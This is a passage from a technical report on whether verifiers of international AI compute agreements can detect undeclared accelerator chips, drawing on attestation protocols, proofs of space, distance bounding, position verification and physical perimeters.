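If the exchange omits 64 customers and each has only a 5% chance of checking, the chance that at least one of them checks is about 96%. The exchange therefore cannot safely omit many people, even if most customers never check.

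For chips, *c* is zero. An omitted customer stands to lose money and does not work for the exchange, whereas a silent chip has no interests of its own and belongs to the party that left it off the registry. The formula therefore gives zero whether there are 64 chips or 64,000.

A verification scheme could give the customer's role to someone else. A seller could check that every accelerator it has delivered appears in the buyer's registry, and a bank could do the same for chips it has accepted as loan collateral. Most chips traded on the open market have someone who could check them this way, and even modest checking could make large omissions risky. Chips that the prover smuggled in or made in its own factory are much less likely to have such a person, and a seller that helped with the smuggling would have good reasons not to check. The solvency method works because the people with the missing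 information are numerous, independent and motivated, and a scheme for chips would have to find or create such people.

### Declarations in escrow

In a parallel case from arms control, a state may be willing to declare its weapons and where it keeps them, but not all at once, since a full list would help an enemy plan an attack. It can put the declaration in cryptographic escrow. It writes one entry for each site or item, adds a long random number to each so that nobody can guess the contents by trial and error, and hands over only the hash of each entry. As trust grows, it reveals the entries one at a time. The other side checks each one against its hash, and inspectors can then visit the site.

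A commitment of this kind is binding, so the state cannot change an entry afterward. This is valuable because the state could otherwise wait to see what foreign intelligence had discovered and adjust its list to match. Instead, it has to decide on the first day what to leave out. If inspectors later learn of the warehouse with the 64 chips, the state cannot claim to have declared it all along, because it has no entry to open.

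Escrow therefore makes an omission harder to repair once someone has found it, but doesn't help anyone find it. A state that leaves out the warehouse hands over hashes that are just as valid as those of a state that has no such warehouse. Even if the number of entries is public, the verifier learns only how many sites the state declared.

Whether inspections can fill the gap depends on whether they start from the registry or the hardware. Auditors check that a ledger's entries are true by picking entries and looking for the goods on the shelf, and check that the ledger is complete by picking goods on the shelf and looking for them in the ledger. Suppose all 1,064 chips are in the declared building. An inspector who picks 30 entries from the registry and asks to see the chips will always find all 30. An inspector who picks 30 chips at random from the racks and looks them up in the registry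 has about an 85% chance of finding at least one that isn't registered.

A cryptographic protocol can do only the first of these by itself, because it can only sample from data. The second needs someone in the building with access to all the racks, and it would still fail if the 64 chips were in the warehouse.

### How devices attest as a group

Researchers developed collective attestation because checking devices one at a time is slow when there are many of them, as in a factory full of sensors or a swarm of robots. Asokan, Brasser and colleagues (2015) proposed *SEDA*, which they believe was the first protocol for attesting a whole swarm, and simulated it with up to a million devices.

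SEDA organises the devices into a tree. The verifier sends a nonce to any one device, which becomes the root. The root contacts its neighbours, they contact theirs, and each device takes the first one that contacts it as its parent. Every parent checks the software of its children. The results then travel back up the tree as two running totals: τ, the number of devices attested, and β, the number that passed. The root signs both totals, together with the nonce and a measurement of its own software, and sends them to the verifier. The root is not included in the totals, so the verifier accepts only if the signature is valid and

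β = τ = *s* − 1,

where *s* is the number of devices in the swarm.

For the declared site, *s* is 1,000 and both totals should be 999. If one declared chip is running the wrong software, it counts towards τ but not β, so the totals differ and the verifier can detect the problem from the report alone. If a declared chip does not respond at all, its parent records τ = −1 for it. A parent adds 1 + τ for each child, so the chip adds nothing to either total. The root then reports 998 for both, and the only sign of a problem is that the totals are below 999.

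The verifier thus notices a missing chip by comparing the report with *s*, which SEDA takes as an input and does not compute. Asokan and colleagues promise only that the verifier learns the number of "participating and correctly operating devices". If the verifier set *s* to 1,064 because it knew that the prover had 1,064 chips, the check would fail, but the verifier would already know what it was trying to find out.

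In SEDA, the party that knows *s* is the swarm's operator, which installs the software on each device, issues the certificates and deploys the devices. The protocol assumes the operator is trustworthy and the adversary is an outsider who has infected some devices with malware. This model suits a factory owner worried about hackers, but in a chip agreement it gives the trusted role to the suspect, because the prover operates the site. If the verifier took over enrolment, it could trust *s* as a count of the chips it had enrolled, but the prover would not bring it the other 64.

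SEDA also has a faster variant that attests only a random sample of devices. In swarms of more than 100,000 devices, checking about 9% gives 95% confidence with a margin of 1%. The protocol picks the sample by applying a fixed function to each device's identity, so a chip with no identity in the swarm can't be selected, however large the sample is.

### An aggregate signature

*SANA* (Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, 2016) removed one of SEDA's weaknesses, the need for the verifier to trust every device that passed results up the tree. In SANA, ordinary routers or cloud servers can relay the results, and the verifier checks a single combined signature. In simulations, the protocol attested a million devices in 2.5 seconds.

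The mathematics makes the role of the list unusually easy to see. Each chip *i* has a secret number *x*ᵢ and a public key *g*^*x*ᵢ. Multiplying the public keys of all 1,000 declared chips gives an aggregate key *g*^*X*, where *X* is the sum of their secret numbers. When the verifier sends a challenge, every healthy chip signs the same message. If *h* is the hash of that message, chip *i*'s signature is *h*^*x*ᵢ, and multiplying the signatures together gives *h*^*X*. The verifier then uses a pairing, a function *e* that lets it compare exponents without knowing them, and checks that

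*e*(*h*^*X*, *g*) = *e*(*h*, *g*^*X*).

If a declared chip does not sign, its secret number is missing from the left exponent but present in the right one, and the equation fails. To make it balance, the verifier has to remove that chip's key from the aggregate, so it learns which chip did not sign. The secret numbers of the 64 undeclared chips appear on neither side, so the equation balances whether or not those chips exist.

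The aggregate key comes from the network's owner, whom SANA assumes to be trusted. Ambrosin and colleagues list "completeness" among the protocol's main goals, but this is narrower than the property that Gloria Z found missing. It means that if the verifier accepts a result "for a given set of provers" (individual devices), then all the provers in that set really did report. The definition takes the set as given, but with AI chips nobody can be sure that the set includes every chip.

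This holds across the field, not just in the two papers. Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols*, reviewed 40 protocols and built a common framework for them. They define a collective protocol as one that lets somebody determine whether a set of provers is trustworthy, and note that the verifier may store the number of provers and the keys it shares with them. Some protocols count a device that does not answer as compromised, while others put it in a separate category. Both treatments apply only to devices from which the protocol expects an answer.

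Some of the 40 protocols have no central verifier. In *PADS* (2018), all the devices exchange results until each has information about all the others, and an outsider can then ask any of them. In another protocol, a device can accuse another, which is then attested by a jury of other devices. A device that accuses a healthy neighbour faces a jury itself in the next round. These arrangements help when the verifier doesn't want to depend on one machine. But even if 1,000 members agree on the state of all 1,000, the verifier still only has information about those members.

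### When an enrolled chip goes missing

A group protocol can also check for devices that disappear. *DARPA* (Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2016) is the standard example of such a "heartbeat" protocol. It was designed to protect attestation against physical attacks, which earlier methods largely did not cover. The name is an acronym and is unrelated to the American defence agency.

Ahmadi and colleagues explain that an attacker usually has to take a device offline for some minimum time to tamper with its hardware. If the other devices check for its presence often enough, they will notice an absence that long and treat the device as physically compromised. Other protocols get a similar effect by changing a shared secret at short intervals, so that a device that misses an update can no longer take part.

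A heartbeat would be useful at the declared site. Without one, the prover could attest 1,000 chips on Monday, move 64 to a secret project on Tuesday, and bring them back before the next check. With a heartbeat, the verifier would learn within minutes that the first chip was missing. The prover could still use a chip secretly while it answered its heartbeats, but that is undeclared use of a declared chip, which the verifier can look for with other tools.

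A more patient prover could falsely report working chips as broken. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that AI chips in large clusters fail often enough that any scheme must allow for replacements. If the prover reported 2% of the 1,000 chips as broken each year, to pick a plausible figure, it would accumulate 64 in a little over three years. The heartbeat would accurately record which chips left and when, but someone would have to inspect the remains to learn whether a chip had been scrapped or moved to the warehouse.

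A heartbeat detects when a chip that has been responding stops. The 64 chips in the example never responded, so there is no change to detect. Missing a secret update doesn't affect them either, since they never had the secret and their operator doesn't want them to take part.

If every accelerator had to join a heartbeat protocol before it left the factory, the protocol would detect any chip that later stopped responding. But someone would first have to compile a complete list of accelerators, which the heartbeat would then keep up to date.

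### What attestation covers in today's GPU clusters

Swarm protocols mostly concern cheap sensors and small embedded devices. Work on attesting groups of data-centre GPUs is more recent and comes from confidential computing.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes confidential computing on a server with several GPUs. The customer's software runs in a virtual machine that the processor isolates using Intel TDX. The customer receives a signed statement about that virtual machine and an attestation report for the GPUs, which release their encryption keys only after the chain of evidence is verified. Traffic between the GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast chip-to-chip connection, is also encrypted.

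*C8s* (2026) extends the idea to Kubernetes, which many companies use to spread work across large numbers of machines. Each machine in the cluster, or node, produces a combined report that includes evidence from its GPUs, and the system checks that evidence alongside the processor's. A verifier could in principle collect these reports from every node at the declared site. This would be quite close to SEDA for accelerators, and it would also need a list of nodes.

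Attestation covers the connections between GPUs less well. On NVIDIA's recent B300 systems, the operator can divide a group of GPUs into partitions of one, two, four or eight and give each partition to a different customer, while all the partitions share the same switches. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a customer in that arrangement can verify the evidence from TDX, the GPUs' confidential mode and ready state, and the health of the part of the network visible from inside the virtual machine. The customer cannot yet get attested evidence of the software that manages the switches, its configuration, or the routing tables that determine which GPUs can reach one another.

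A verifier trying to find unknown chips through their connections would want those routing tables. The paper also leaves the larger networks between servers, such as InfiniBand, for future work. So a customer can currently get good evidence about a handful of GPUs but only limited evidence about how they connect to anything else.

### If every device reported its neighbours

Better engineering could close that gap, so the version to test is the strongest one, in which every accelerator, switch and network card at the declared site attests, nobody can tamper with them, and each one reports every device at the other end of its cables.

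The verifier can assemble these reports into a map of all the enrolled devices and everything directly connected to them. If the prover plugs one of the 64 silent chips into an enrolled switch, the switch will report a live link to a device that cannot identify itself. The general proof does not rule out this kind of detection, because it assumes that silent chips don't affect the enrolled devices, and a live link changes what the switch reports.

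Mutual attestation improves on ordinary attestation because it can provide a kind of upper bound. If every port on every enrolled device is either empty or connected to another enrolled device, no other chip can exchange data with the enrolled devices over those ports. The verifier would then know that the cluster has, say, exactly 1,000 accelerators, which would be enough to enforce a rule on the size of a single cluster.

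It isn't enough for a rule on how many chips the prover has. Let *N*₁ be the number of accelerators in the closed group and *N*₂ the number everywhere else, so that

*N* = *N*₁ + *N*₂.

The neighbour reports establish that *N*₁ is 1,000. They contain no information about *N*₂, because no cable connects the two networks. If the prover connects the 64 chips to one another through their own switch, even in the next room, all the neighbour reports at the declared site will be complete and correct, and none will list those chips.

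A real data centre would not form a perfectly closed group either. It needs connections to storage, management systems and usually the internet, so some ports have to lead to devices outside the scheme. O'Gara and colleagues note that switches and network cards receive information only about the devices directly connected to them. An enrolled switch might report an unknown device on port 12, but it could not determine whether one machine or 64 accelerators lay behind that port. The verifier would have to send someone to follow the cable or require everything on the other side to attest too.

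O'Gara and colleagues warn of the same danger in reporting. A developer could report some of its training activity and conceal the rest unless the verifier understands how a cluster is configured and which devices belong to it. Cluster-management software already gives operators detailed information about their own networks, but O'Gara and colleagues doubt that it could withstand an operator who wants to deceive the verifier. Their open research questions include how to securely identify different kinds of device and how to combine the devices' separate attestations into one system.

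Manufacturers could go further and restrict which chips can work together. O'Gara and colleagues discuss two designs. In one, the manufacturer assembles chips into a fixed pod, and they exchange data at high speed only with one another. In the other, each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any chip that tries to connect, up to a cap that only a trusted authority can raise. Encrypting all traffic that leaves a chip would help enforce such limits, since a chip without the right key could not use the data.

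These controls would prevent the prover from adding its 64 hidden chips to the declared cluster to create a faster cluster of 1,064. That matters to a prover that wants the largest possible training run, but less to one that wants a small secret project, because the hidden chips can work on their own. If the hidden chips had the same controls built in, they too would need permission to form a cluster. But like the locks that Baker and colleagues consider, the controls would not affect chips made without them.

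Separation may also become less of a disadvantage if developers can spread training across many sites, as Harack and colleagues assume. O'Gara and colleagues think a verifier would then struggle to tell how many clusters had contributed to a run, even among clusters it knew about.

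## Can timed challenges show that a prover has no spare hardware?

A processor can perform only so many operations a second, a memory chip can hold only so many bits, and no signal travels faster than light. A verifier can use these limits to set tasks that a prover can finish in time only with a certain amount of hardware. Finishing in time shows that the prover has at least that much. It can show that the prover has no more only if the verifier already knows that no other device is available to help. When a single device of known size is cut off from everything else, timed challenges can put an upper bound on its free memory.

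### Showing a capacity and denying one

As with the harder tasks considered earlier, a prover can always leave its extra chips idle. Let *S*(*N*) be the set of transcripts, response times included, that a prover with *N* accelerators can produce. If idle chips leave the others undisturbed, then

*S*(1,000) ⊆ *S*(1,064).

The cheating site, with 1,064 chips, could give every answer that the honest site could give with 1,000, and it could finish some tasks faster. A fast enough answer would therefore show that a site has more than 1,000 chips, but a slower one could come from either site.

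Proofs of work are the simplest example, and *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) describes a typical one. The verifier sends a random number *y*, and the prover must find *x* and *z* such that the hash of *x* ‖ *y* ‖ *z* ends in *n* zero bits. With a good hash function, the only method is trial and error, and each extra zero bit doubles the expected work. The verifier can check the solution with a single hash.

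Suppose that each accelerator can try 10 billion candidates a second, and that *n* is 50. The 1,000 declared chips would need about 113 seconds on average, and all 1,064 chips would need about 106. Over many puzzles, an average of 106 seconds would show that the prover has more computing power than it declared. But the prover can leave the 64 undeclared chips idle and average 113 seconds. The times therefore give only a lower bound on the prover's computing speed. They don't give one on its number of chips, because a few hundred faster chips, or chips rented in another country, could produce the same times.

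A proof of space does the same for memory. *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* (Ball and Guan, 2026) describes it as a two-phase protocol. In the long first phase, the verifier sends a short random seed, and the prover expands it into *N* bits of data and stores them. In the second phase, the verifier asks for the data at random positions and sets a short deadline, so that the prover can't keep only the seed and rebuild the data when the questions arrive. The seed must therefore take a long time to expand, and even a slightly compressed copy of the data must not expand quickly.

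A prover that passes has committed roughly *N* bits, but how close to *N* depends on the assumptions. In one of Ball and Guan's constructions, a cheating prover needs almost the full *N* bits. In another, which relies on weaker cryptographic assumptions, the guarantee falls to *N*^(1/*c*) for some constant *c*, which can be far less. Neither construction guarantees more than *N* bits. If each of the 1,000 declared chips has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, a perfect proof of space shows that the prover has at least 80,000 GB, so the cheating site, which has 85,120 GB, also passes.

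### One machine posing as several

Douceur was worried about the opposite error, mistaking one machine for many. Peer-to-peer networks often spread copies of a file or a computation across several machines, so that one hostile machine can do little harm. This protection fails if one machine can use many names, which he called a Sybil attack. He proved that such attacks are always possible without a trusted authority to certify identities, except under unrealistic conditions.

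His first result is that if the verifier demands only what the weakest acceptable device can do, a device with *ρ* times those resources can pass as *ρ* devices. If the prover's newest chips were four times as fast as the slowest chip the verifier accepts, 250 of them could pass a speed test as 1,000. His second result is that the verifier must test all the identities at the same time. Otherwise a single device can pass under any number of identities, one after another, by freeing its resources after each test.

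Storage is a partial exception to the second result, because data takes up space for as long as it is kept. The verifier can keep asking for new excerpts and will eventually catch a device that has been reusing the same storage under several names. But the test occupies most of the device's storage for as long as it lasts, leaving little for other work. Douceur suggests that the stored data could be useful in its own right, encrypted differently for each device.

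Asking the devices to vouch for one another makes the problem worse, because if the verifier accepts any identity that *q* accepted identities vouch for, an attacker that can get *q* identities accepted can add as many more as it wants.

The vendor of attested chips certifies one key per chip, which makes it the authority that Douceur's network lacks. Sybil attacks become a threat again if keys leak, or if the verifier has to accept older hardware with no keys. Suppose sales records show that the prover bought 1,064 such chips, and the verifier asks all of them to answer. The prover could make 1,000 chips pose as 1,064 and use the other 64 in secret. A simultaneous test of speed or storage would make this difficult, because 1,000 chips would have to do the work of 1,064.

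The sales records make that test useful because they give the prover a reason to appear to have more hardware than it does. Without them, a prover under a chip limit wants to appear to have less, and it can do so simply by letting several machines pass as one or keeping some out of the test. Douceur's tests do not address that, and they don't need to in a peer-to-peer network, where a member's second computer at home does no harm.

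### Filling a device of known size

Another family of tests does seem to produce an upper bound. Suppose the verifier knows that a device can hold *C* bits, and can show that it is currently holding at least *M* bits of the verifier's data. Then

free memory ≤ *C* − *M*.

The protocol gives only the lower bound *M*. The verifier gets the upper bound by subtracting *M* from a total it learned some other way, for example by examining the hardware.

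*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) uses this idea in a protocol for cleaning small sensors that malware might have infected. The verifier sends enough random bits to fill all the sensor's writable memory, and the sensor sends them back. Random data cannot be compressed, so a sensor that returns every bit has no room left for malware.

Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik have the sensor return a short keyed checksum of the data. The key is the last part of the random data, so the sensor must store everything else before it can start on the checksum. With an ordinary hash, the sensor could process the bits as they arrived, throw each one away, and keep its malware.

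To save more time, the verifier can check a random sample of the memory. If a fraction *p* of the blocks is missing and the verifier checks *n* of them, its chance of finding at least one missing block is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The same formula gives the chance that customers notice an omitted balance.

Perito and Tsudik work this out for a sensor with 640 kilobytes of memory, divided into 5,120 blocks. If malware occupies 1% of them and the verifier checks 512, it finds the malware with a probability of about 99.4%. (The paper prints 99.94%, but its formula gives the lower figure.)

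The protocol does not need precise timing, but it does require unmodified hardware, since an extra memory chip would make *C* larger than the verifier thinks. The sensor must also keep "complete radio silence" towards everyone except the verifier, because a second device could store part of the random data for it. Perito and Tsudik left attacks with a second device to future work and suggested that the verifier could jam the sensor's radio.

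### An 80 GB accelerator

Cankaya proposes a similar test for AI servers, the memory challenge, which is a timed question about what a machine is storing. It is an optional addition to the network taps in his design. To show that a machine has no free memory, the verifier fills the memory with incompressible noise and then asks for random parts of it under a time limit. Cankaya estimates that filling the fast memory of a whole pod (a group of up to a few hundred accelerators) would take tens of minutes, and filling the servers' solid-state drives would take hours.

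Take one accelerator with 80 GB of memory. An AI model has to be in memory to run, so a chip full of noise can't do much secret work. Suppose the prover nevertheless keeps back 1% of the memory, or 800 megabytes (MB), for a small hidden program, or 0.1%, which is 80 MB. Cankaya's figures for random sampling give the following chances of catching it:

| Blocks checked | 800 MB kept back | 80 MB kept back |
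|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95.0% |

These chances depend on the fraction of memory that is missing, not on its total size, so a chip with ten times as much memory would need no more checks. The test looks like a low-effort and convincing way to show that a chip's memory is full.

But the table assumes that a missing block leads to a wrong answer. If the prover stores the missing 800 MB on a second device, the accelerator can fetch any block the verifier asks for, and every answer will be correct. Only the delay can then reveal the second device, however many checks the verifier runs. So the test shows that the accelerator has no free memory only if no other device can hold the data and answer in time. To use the test as evidence that the prover has no spare hardware, a verifier would have to assume that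 there is none within reach.

The 64 silent chips could serve as such helpers. Together they have 5,120 GB of memory, enough to hold the noise meant for 64 of the declared chips. The prover could also leave them out of the challenge. All 1,000 declared chips would then be filled with noise as required, and the 64 others would be free for secret work.

### How far away a helper can be

Cankaya relies on distant memory taking longer to read. By his figures, a server reads its own main memory in about 70 to 200 nanoseconds (ns). Data centres also use RDMA, a technique that lets one machine read another's memory directly over the network, which takes about 1,000 to 2,000 ns. On a well-tuned connection, timing varies randomly by tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds, so the difference should be visible.

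A signal takes about 5 ns to travel one metre of optical fibre, and a request and its answer together take 10 ns per metre. If the verifier accepts answers that arrive up to Δ later than a local read would, a helper that responds instantly can be as far away as

*d* = Δ / (10 ns per metre).

A tolerance of 1 microsecond therefore allows a helper up to about 100 metres away, anywhere in a typical data hall or in the building next door. Most of the delay in an ordinary RDMA read comes from the equipment, not the cable, so this tolerance would still catch many ordinary servers at much shorter distances. However, a state that wanted to cheat could build faster equipment, limited only by the speed of the signal.

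The verifier could reduce the tolerance to 100 ns, which would limit the helper to a distance of 10 metres. Neighbouring racks would still be within range, and random variation would cause some honest machines to fail. The timing device also has to be beside the machine it tests. If the verifier sent its challenges over the internet and allowed for 10 ms of variation, the helper could be 1,000 kilometres away.

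Cankaya writes that, as far as he knows, nobody has yet shown that a timing probe on a network can distinguish the contents of one server's memory from another's. Most of the earlier systems he reviews place the probe very close to the memory, such as on a SIM card inside a phone or in a secure area of the host computer's processor. He expects that one probe for each group of tightly linked accelerators would cost far less than the accelerators, but the probes would have to withstand attacks by a hostile state.

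### Distance bounding

Cryptographers call this use of timing "distance bounding". The verifier sends an unpredictable challenge, the device answers at once, and the round-trip time limits how far away the answering device can be. Classic protocols exchange single bits so that computing the answer takes almost no time. Payment cards use a version with 32-bit messages to stop thieves from relaying a card's signal to a distant shop.

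A device can seem farther away than it is by delaying its answer, but it cannot seem nearer. The round-trip time therefore shows that a device within a certain radius answered, but not that it is the only device there.

In *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, Bursuc, Gil-Pons and colleagues combine distance bounding with secure erasure. They point out that earlier erasure protocols fail trivially if the device can hand the work to another machine. Instead of requiring complete isolation, they assume only that any helper is too far away to answer within the time limit. The verifier fills the device's memory and then runs a series of fast rounds, asking for one random block in each. The helper can have unlimited memory and computing power, and can even replace everything stored on the device between rounds, but it can't take part between a challenge and its answer.

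Under this assumption, they prove that a device with too much of its memory kept back will almost certainly fail. In one of their protocols, the device builds the data itself from a short seed, which saves the verifier from sending it all. The method of building it makes a missing block slow to recompute. To hide 6 kilobytes of malware in a device with 100 kilobytes of memory, an attacker would have to pass each round with at most a 94% chance. After 112 rounds, its chance of passing them all would be below one in 1,000. (This figure applies to a broad class of attackers but not to all of them.)

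This improves on radio silence, and it suits a cheap sensor on a factory wall, where an attacker's computer is probably in another building. In a data centre, however, the prover decides what is in the next rack. Under Bursuc and colleagues' method, the verifier only has to guarantee that the area within a certain radius of the device is empty, but it still needs some other way to know that.

### Why colluding devices can fake a position

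One timing device gives only a radius. To check an exact position, several verifiers could surround the claimed location and each send a challenge that must be answered on time. *Position Based Cryptography* (Chandran, Goyal and colleagues, 2009) proves that this cannot be secure in the standard model, because attackers elsewhere can also answer every challenge on time. The model assumes that attackers can receive and store everything the verifiers send.

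A one-dimensional example shows how the attack works. Two verifiers are at the ends of a 200-metre fibre, and the prover claims to be at the midpoint. Each verifier sends half of a challenge. The halves meet at the midpoint at 500 ns, the device there computes an answer from both, and the answer reaches the two ends at 1,000 ns.

Now suppose that the prover has no device at the midpoint, but has one 40 metres from the left end and another 40 metres from the right end. Each device receives the nearer verifier's half of the challenge after 200 ns and forwards a copy to the other device, 120 metres away, where it arrives 600 ns later, at 800 ns. Each device now has both halves, computes the answer, and sends it 40 metres back to the nearer verifier. Both answers arrive at exactly 1,000 ns.

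No timing measurement can expose these two devices, because their answers arrive exactly when an honest device's would. Stronger cryptography doesn't help either, because the devices don't break any encryption. They do the same calculation as an honest device, but in two places where it should not have been possible.

The attack depends on copying the challenge and passing it on, and the known exceptions all interfere with that step. Chandran and colleagues themselves found one, the bounded retrieval model, which makes secure positioning possible by assuming that verifiers can broadcast more data than attackers can keep or forward in full. According to *Position-Based Cryptography And Multiparty Communication Complexity* (2017), the proofs also need the strong assumption that an attacker cannot compute a joint function of the inputs it receives. A verifier facing a state with its own fibre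 network would have trouble justifying either assumption.

### What quantum messages change

Quantum physics offers another way to prevent copying, because nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. An attacker that intercepts a quantum challenge can keep it or pass it on, but not both. This protection is incomplete, though researchers did not see that at first. Attackers can share entangled (linked) quantum particles in advance, then teleport a quantum state from one attacker to another by sending only ordinary messages.

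Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues showed in *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* that secure position verification is possible if the attackers share no entanglement, but that a general attack breaks every scheme if they can share an unlimited amount. Later work has concentrated on attackers with limited entanglement. *Efficient Multi-basis Quantum Position Verification Secure against Generalized Adversaries* (2025), for instance, analyses attackers whose shared state is limited to a fixed number of qubits on each side. The known general attack uses an exponential amount of entanglement. According to *Private Proofs of When and Where* (2026), the central question of the field is whether a protocol can be proved secure against attackers with only a polynomial amount.

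In the newest result, *Breaking the Bounded Entanglement Barrier for Quantum Position Verification* (Behera and Goyal, 2026), the verifiers give the prover a qubit to store, and one of them asks for it back at a random moment. Two attackers who know when the request will come can fake this with one entangled pair, which they use to move the qubit to the correct side. If they do not know when, they must be ready at every possible moment, and each moment uses up more entanglement, whereas honest parties act only once.

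If time were continuous, there would be infinitely many possible moments, and no finite amount of entanglement would let the attackers win. Behera and Goyal acknowledge that no real system can work this way. With a clock that has a finite number of ticks, the designers can make the attackers need more resources than the honest parties by any polynomial factor they choose. Attackers with enough resources can still win.

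The concrete guarantee is weak so far. It covers attackers whose chance of success is at least (1 − 10⁻⁷)^*k*, where *k* must be smaller than the number of rounds. To cover attackers who succeed 1% of the time, *k* must be about 46 million, and the protocol would need even more rounds. Better proofs may well reduce this number. The model also assumes that attackers exchange only classical messages during the protocol, not qubits.

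### What a verified position would add to the count

Even if all these problems were solved, a verifier could confirm the exact position only of devices that answered. It could then place the 1,000 attested chips in the declared building, which attestation alone cannot do. This would give a better lower bound, but the verifier still could not locate the 64 silent chips, because they would not answer.

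The impossibility theorem concerns devices that lie about where they are, so it doesn't explain why a verifier can't count silent chips. It covers only what verifiers can learn from messages and their timing. An inspector who reads serial numbers at the rack can establish a device's position without contradicting the theorem.

The theorem shows that hidden devices can make evidence about declared ones unreliable. A few hidden machines in the right places could make a chip seem to be where it isn't. Secret keys give the verifier some protection. If the timed answer depends on a key that exists in only one chip, a helper without the key cannot answer, so the chip must be within range. But this fails if the prover can extract the key, or can make the chip compute answers in advance and pass them to the helper.

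### Testing an isolated device

The results are much stronger when a device is physically isolated so that no helper can reach it. A verifier that knows the device's capacity can fill it, check a few thousand blocks, and conclude with high confidence that almost nothing else is stored there. The verifier doesn't need nanosecond timing to exclude a helper. If it sends truly random data instead of a seed, the device also can't recompute missing blocks.

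The test must leave a small amount of memory for the program that runs it. Perito and Tsudik's basic version of this program took up about 11 kilobytes on their sensor, and they would keep it in memory that software cannot alter. On a server, the verifier also has to account for every kind of storage, and Cankaya lists the leftover capacity in flash drives, which nobody can fully erase, as an open problem.

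Perito and Tsudik designed the procedure so that a verifier could erase a device and load new software, confident that no old code remained. In an AI agreement, the same procedure could remove a forbidden model from a declared accelerator before the accelerator returned to approved work. The result holds only for the moment of the test, because the accelerator needs its memory back to resume work.

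At a whole site, the verifier has to test all the chips simultaneously, as Douceur's point implies. If it tested the 1,000 declared chips one at a time, the other 999 could hold data for the chip under test, and every chip could pass while hiding something. If it filled all 1,000 at once, no declared chip would have room for another's data. Undeclared hardware inside the isolated area could still hold it, including the servers' own memory and drives if the verifier has not filled those too. If the 64 silent chips were there, they would provide 5,120 GB of space to hide data, and the declared chips could pass every check. Someone therefore has to search the area before the test begins and make sure that nothing enters until it ends.

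## What must a sealed perimeter guarantee?

A perimeter is a physical boundary where somebody controls and records the equipment and signals that cross it. Around a data centre, it might consist of a fence, guarded gates, cameras, and monitoring devices on every network cable. It can provide the isolated area that a timed memory challenge needs. It can also provide evidence about chips that never answer a challenge, because guards and cameras work whether or not a chip responds.

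A verifier worried about the 64 silent chips might want to establish any of three claims:

- No silent chip is inside the perimeter.
- A silent chip inside the perimeter cannot deliver its results outside.
- No silent chip exists anywhere else.

A perimeter can support the claims about chips inside it and about results, but not the claim about chips elsewhere. Suppose the prover keeps the 64 chips in a warehouse in another province. At the declared site, the guards record the same deliveries, the cameras show the same racks, and the cables carry the same traffic as if the warehouse were empty. The indistinguishability argument therefore applies to gate records and video as it does to messages, even if every declared site in the country has a perfect perimeter.

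A perimeter does keep chips at the declared site from reaching the warehouse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes joint monitoring of the gates to prevent chip theft. Tracing chips that never passed through a declared site requires other evidence, such as production and sales records.

### Conditions for each claim

To show that no silent chip is inside, the verifier has to know how many accelerators are there. Inspectors can't recount them every hour, so they count once, when the boundary closes, and then keep track of changes:

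*N*(*t*) = *N*(0) + *A* − *R*,

where *N*(0) is the opening count, *A* is the number of accelerators that have entered since then, and *R* is the number that have left. If *N*(*t*) is 1,000 and inspectors have matched all 1,000 to enrolled devices, there is no silent chip inside. But an error in the opening count never goes away. If the inventory missed the 64 chips, every later total is 64 too low, however well the guards watch the gates.

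Signals don't appear in this equation, so a site with an unmonitored radio link could still show that it has no silent chips. To show that results cannot get out, the verifier needs to know every route by which data could leave, but not how many chips are inside. A person could carry data out on a storage drive in a pocket, so both claims depend on controlling physical movement.

| Condition | Claim that needs it | What a failure permits |
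|---|---|---|
| Complete inventory when the boundary closes | No silent chip inside | The 64 chips are already in the building and stay there |
| No unrecorded movement of equipment | Both | The prover brings in chips later, or carries results out on a drive |
| No signal path except monitored links | Results cannot leave | Silent chips send out results and receive instructions |
| Evidence of tampering | Both | The prover alters a camera, seal or network monitor, and the verifier trusts false records |
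| No gap in surveillance | Both | The prover moves chips or data while nobody is watching |

A gap in surveillance harms the two claims differently. If the cameras fail for a night, the prover could bring in 64 chips in only eight servers, assuming eight chips per server. Inspectors can restore the claim about chips by repeating the inventory, but not the claim about results, because they cannot recover a model that left the building that night.

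Tamper-evident equipment reveals interference only when somebody inspects it. If an inspector visits once a month and finds a broken seal, the verifier has to discard every record made since the previous visit that depended on that seal. The verifier also has to establish separately whether the cameras and sensors were reliable in the first place.

Harack and colleagues write that a prover has "ample tools" for showing that a data centre contains particular hardware and nothing else. Inspectors would work intensively at the start, then return when the prover changed its equipment, when the verifier demanded a visit, and at random. Between visits, overlapping sensors would monitor for tampering without detecting what the chips were computing.

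Elsewhere in the same report, Harack and colleagues are more cautious, warning that equipment becomes easier to hide as it gets smaller and that small drones could carry it into a facility. These risks make both claims harder to support, though drones seem more likely to carry in a tiny transmitter than eight servers.

Arms control offers a partial precedent. Harack and colleagues credit the success of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty to a device that let the United States confirm that Soviet missiles leaving a particular facility complied with it. Engineers had started work on such methods years before the treaty was signed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites the monitoring rules of START, a later nuclear treaty, and estimates that gate monitoring for data centres would take less than two years to set up. According to the paper, ordinary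 fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides can monitor them.

But missiles are much larger than chips. An inspector at a missile factory can wave through any vehicle too small to hold a missile, whereas guards at a data centre have to check toolboxes for accelerators and pockets for storage drives.

### Taps on the cables

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed design for monitoring a data centre's network links. Its "Secure Gateway Device" monitors every cable that carries information between the data centre and the outside world, to stop the results of a hidden computation from leaving unnoticed. The device doesn't monitor traffic between servers inside, so the computation itself could still take place.

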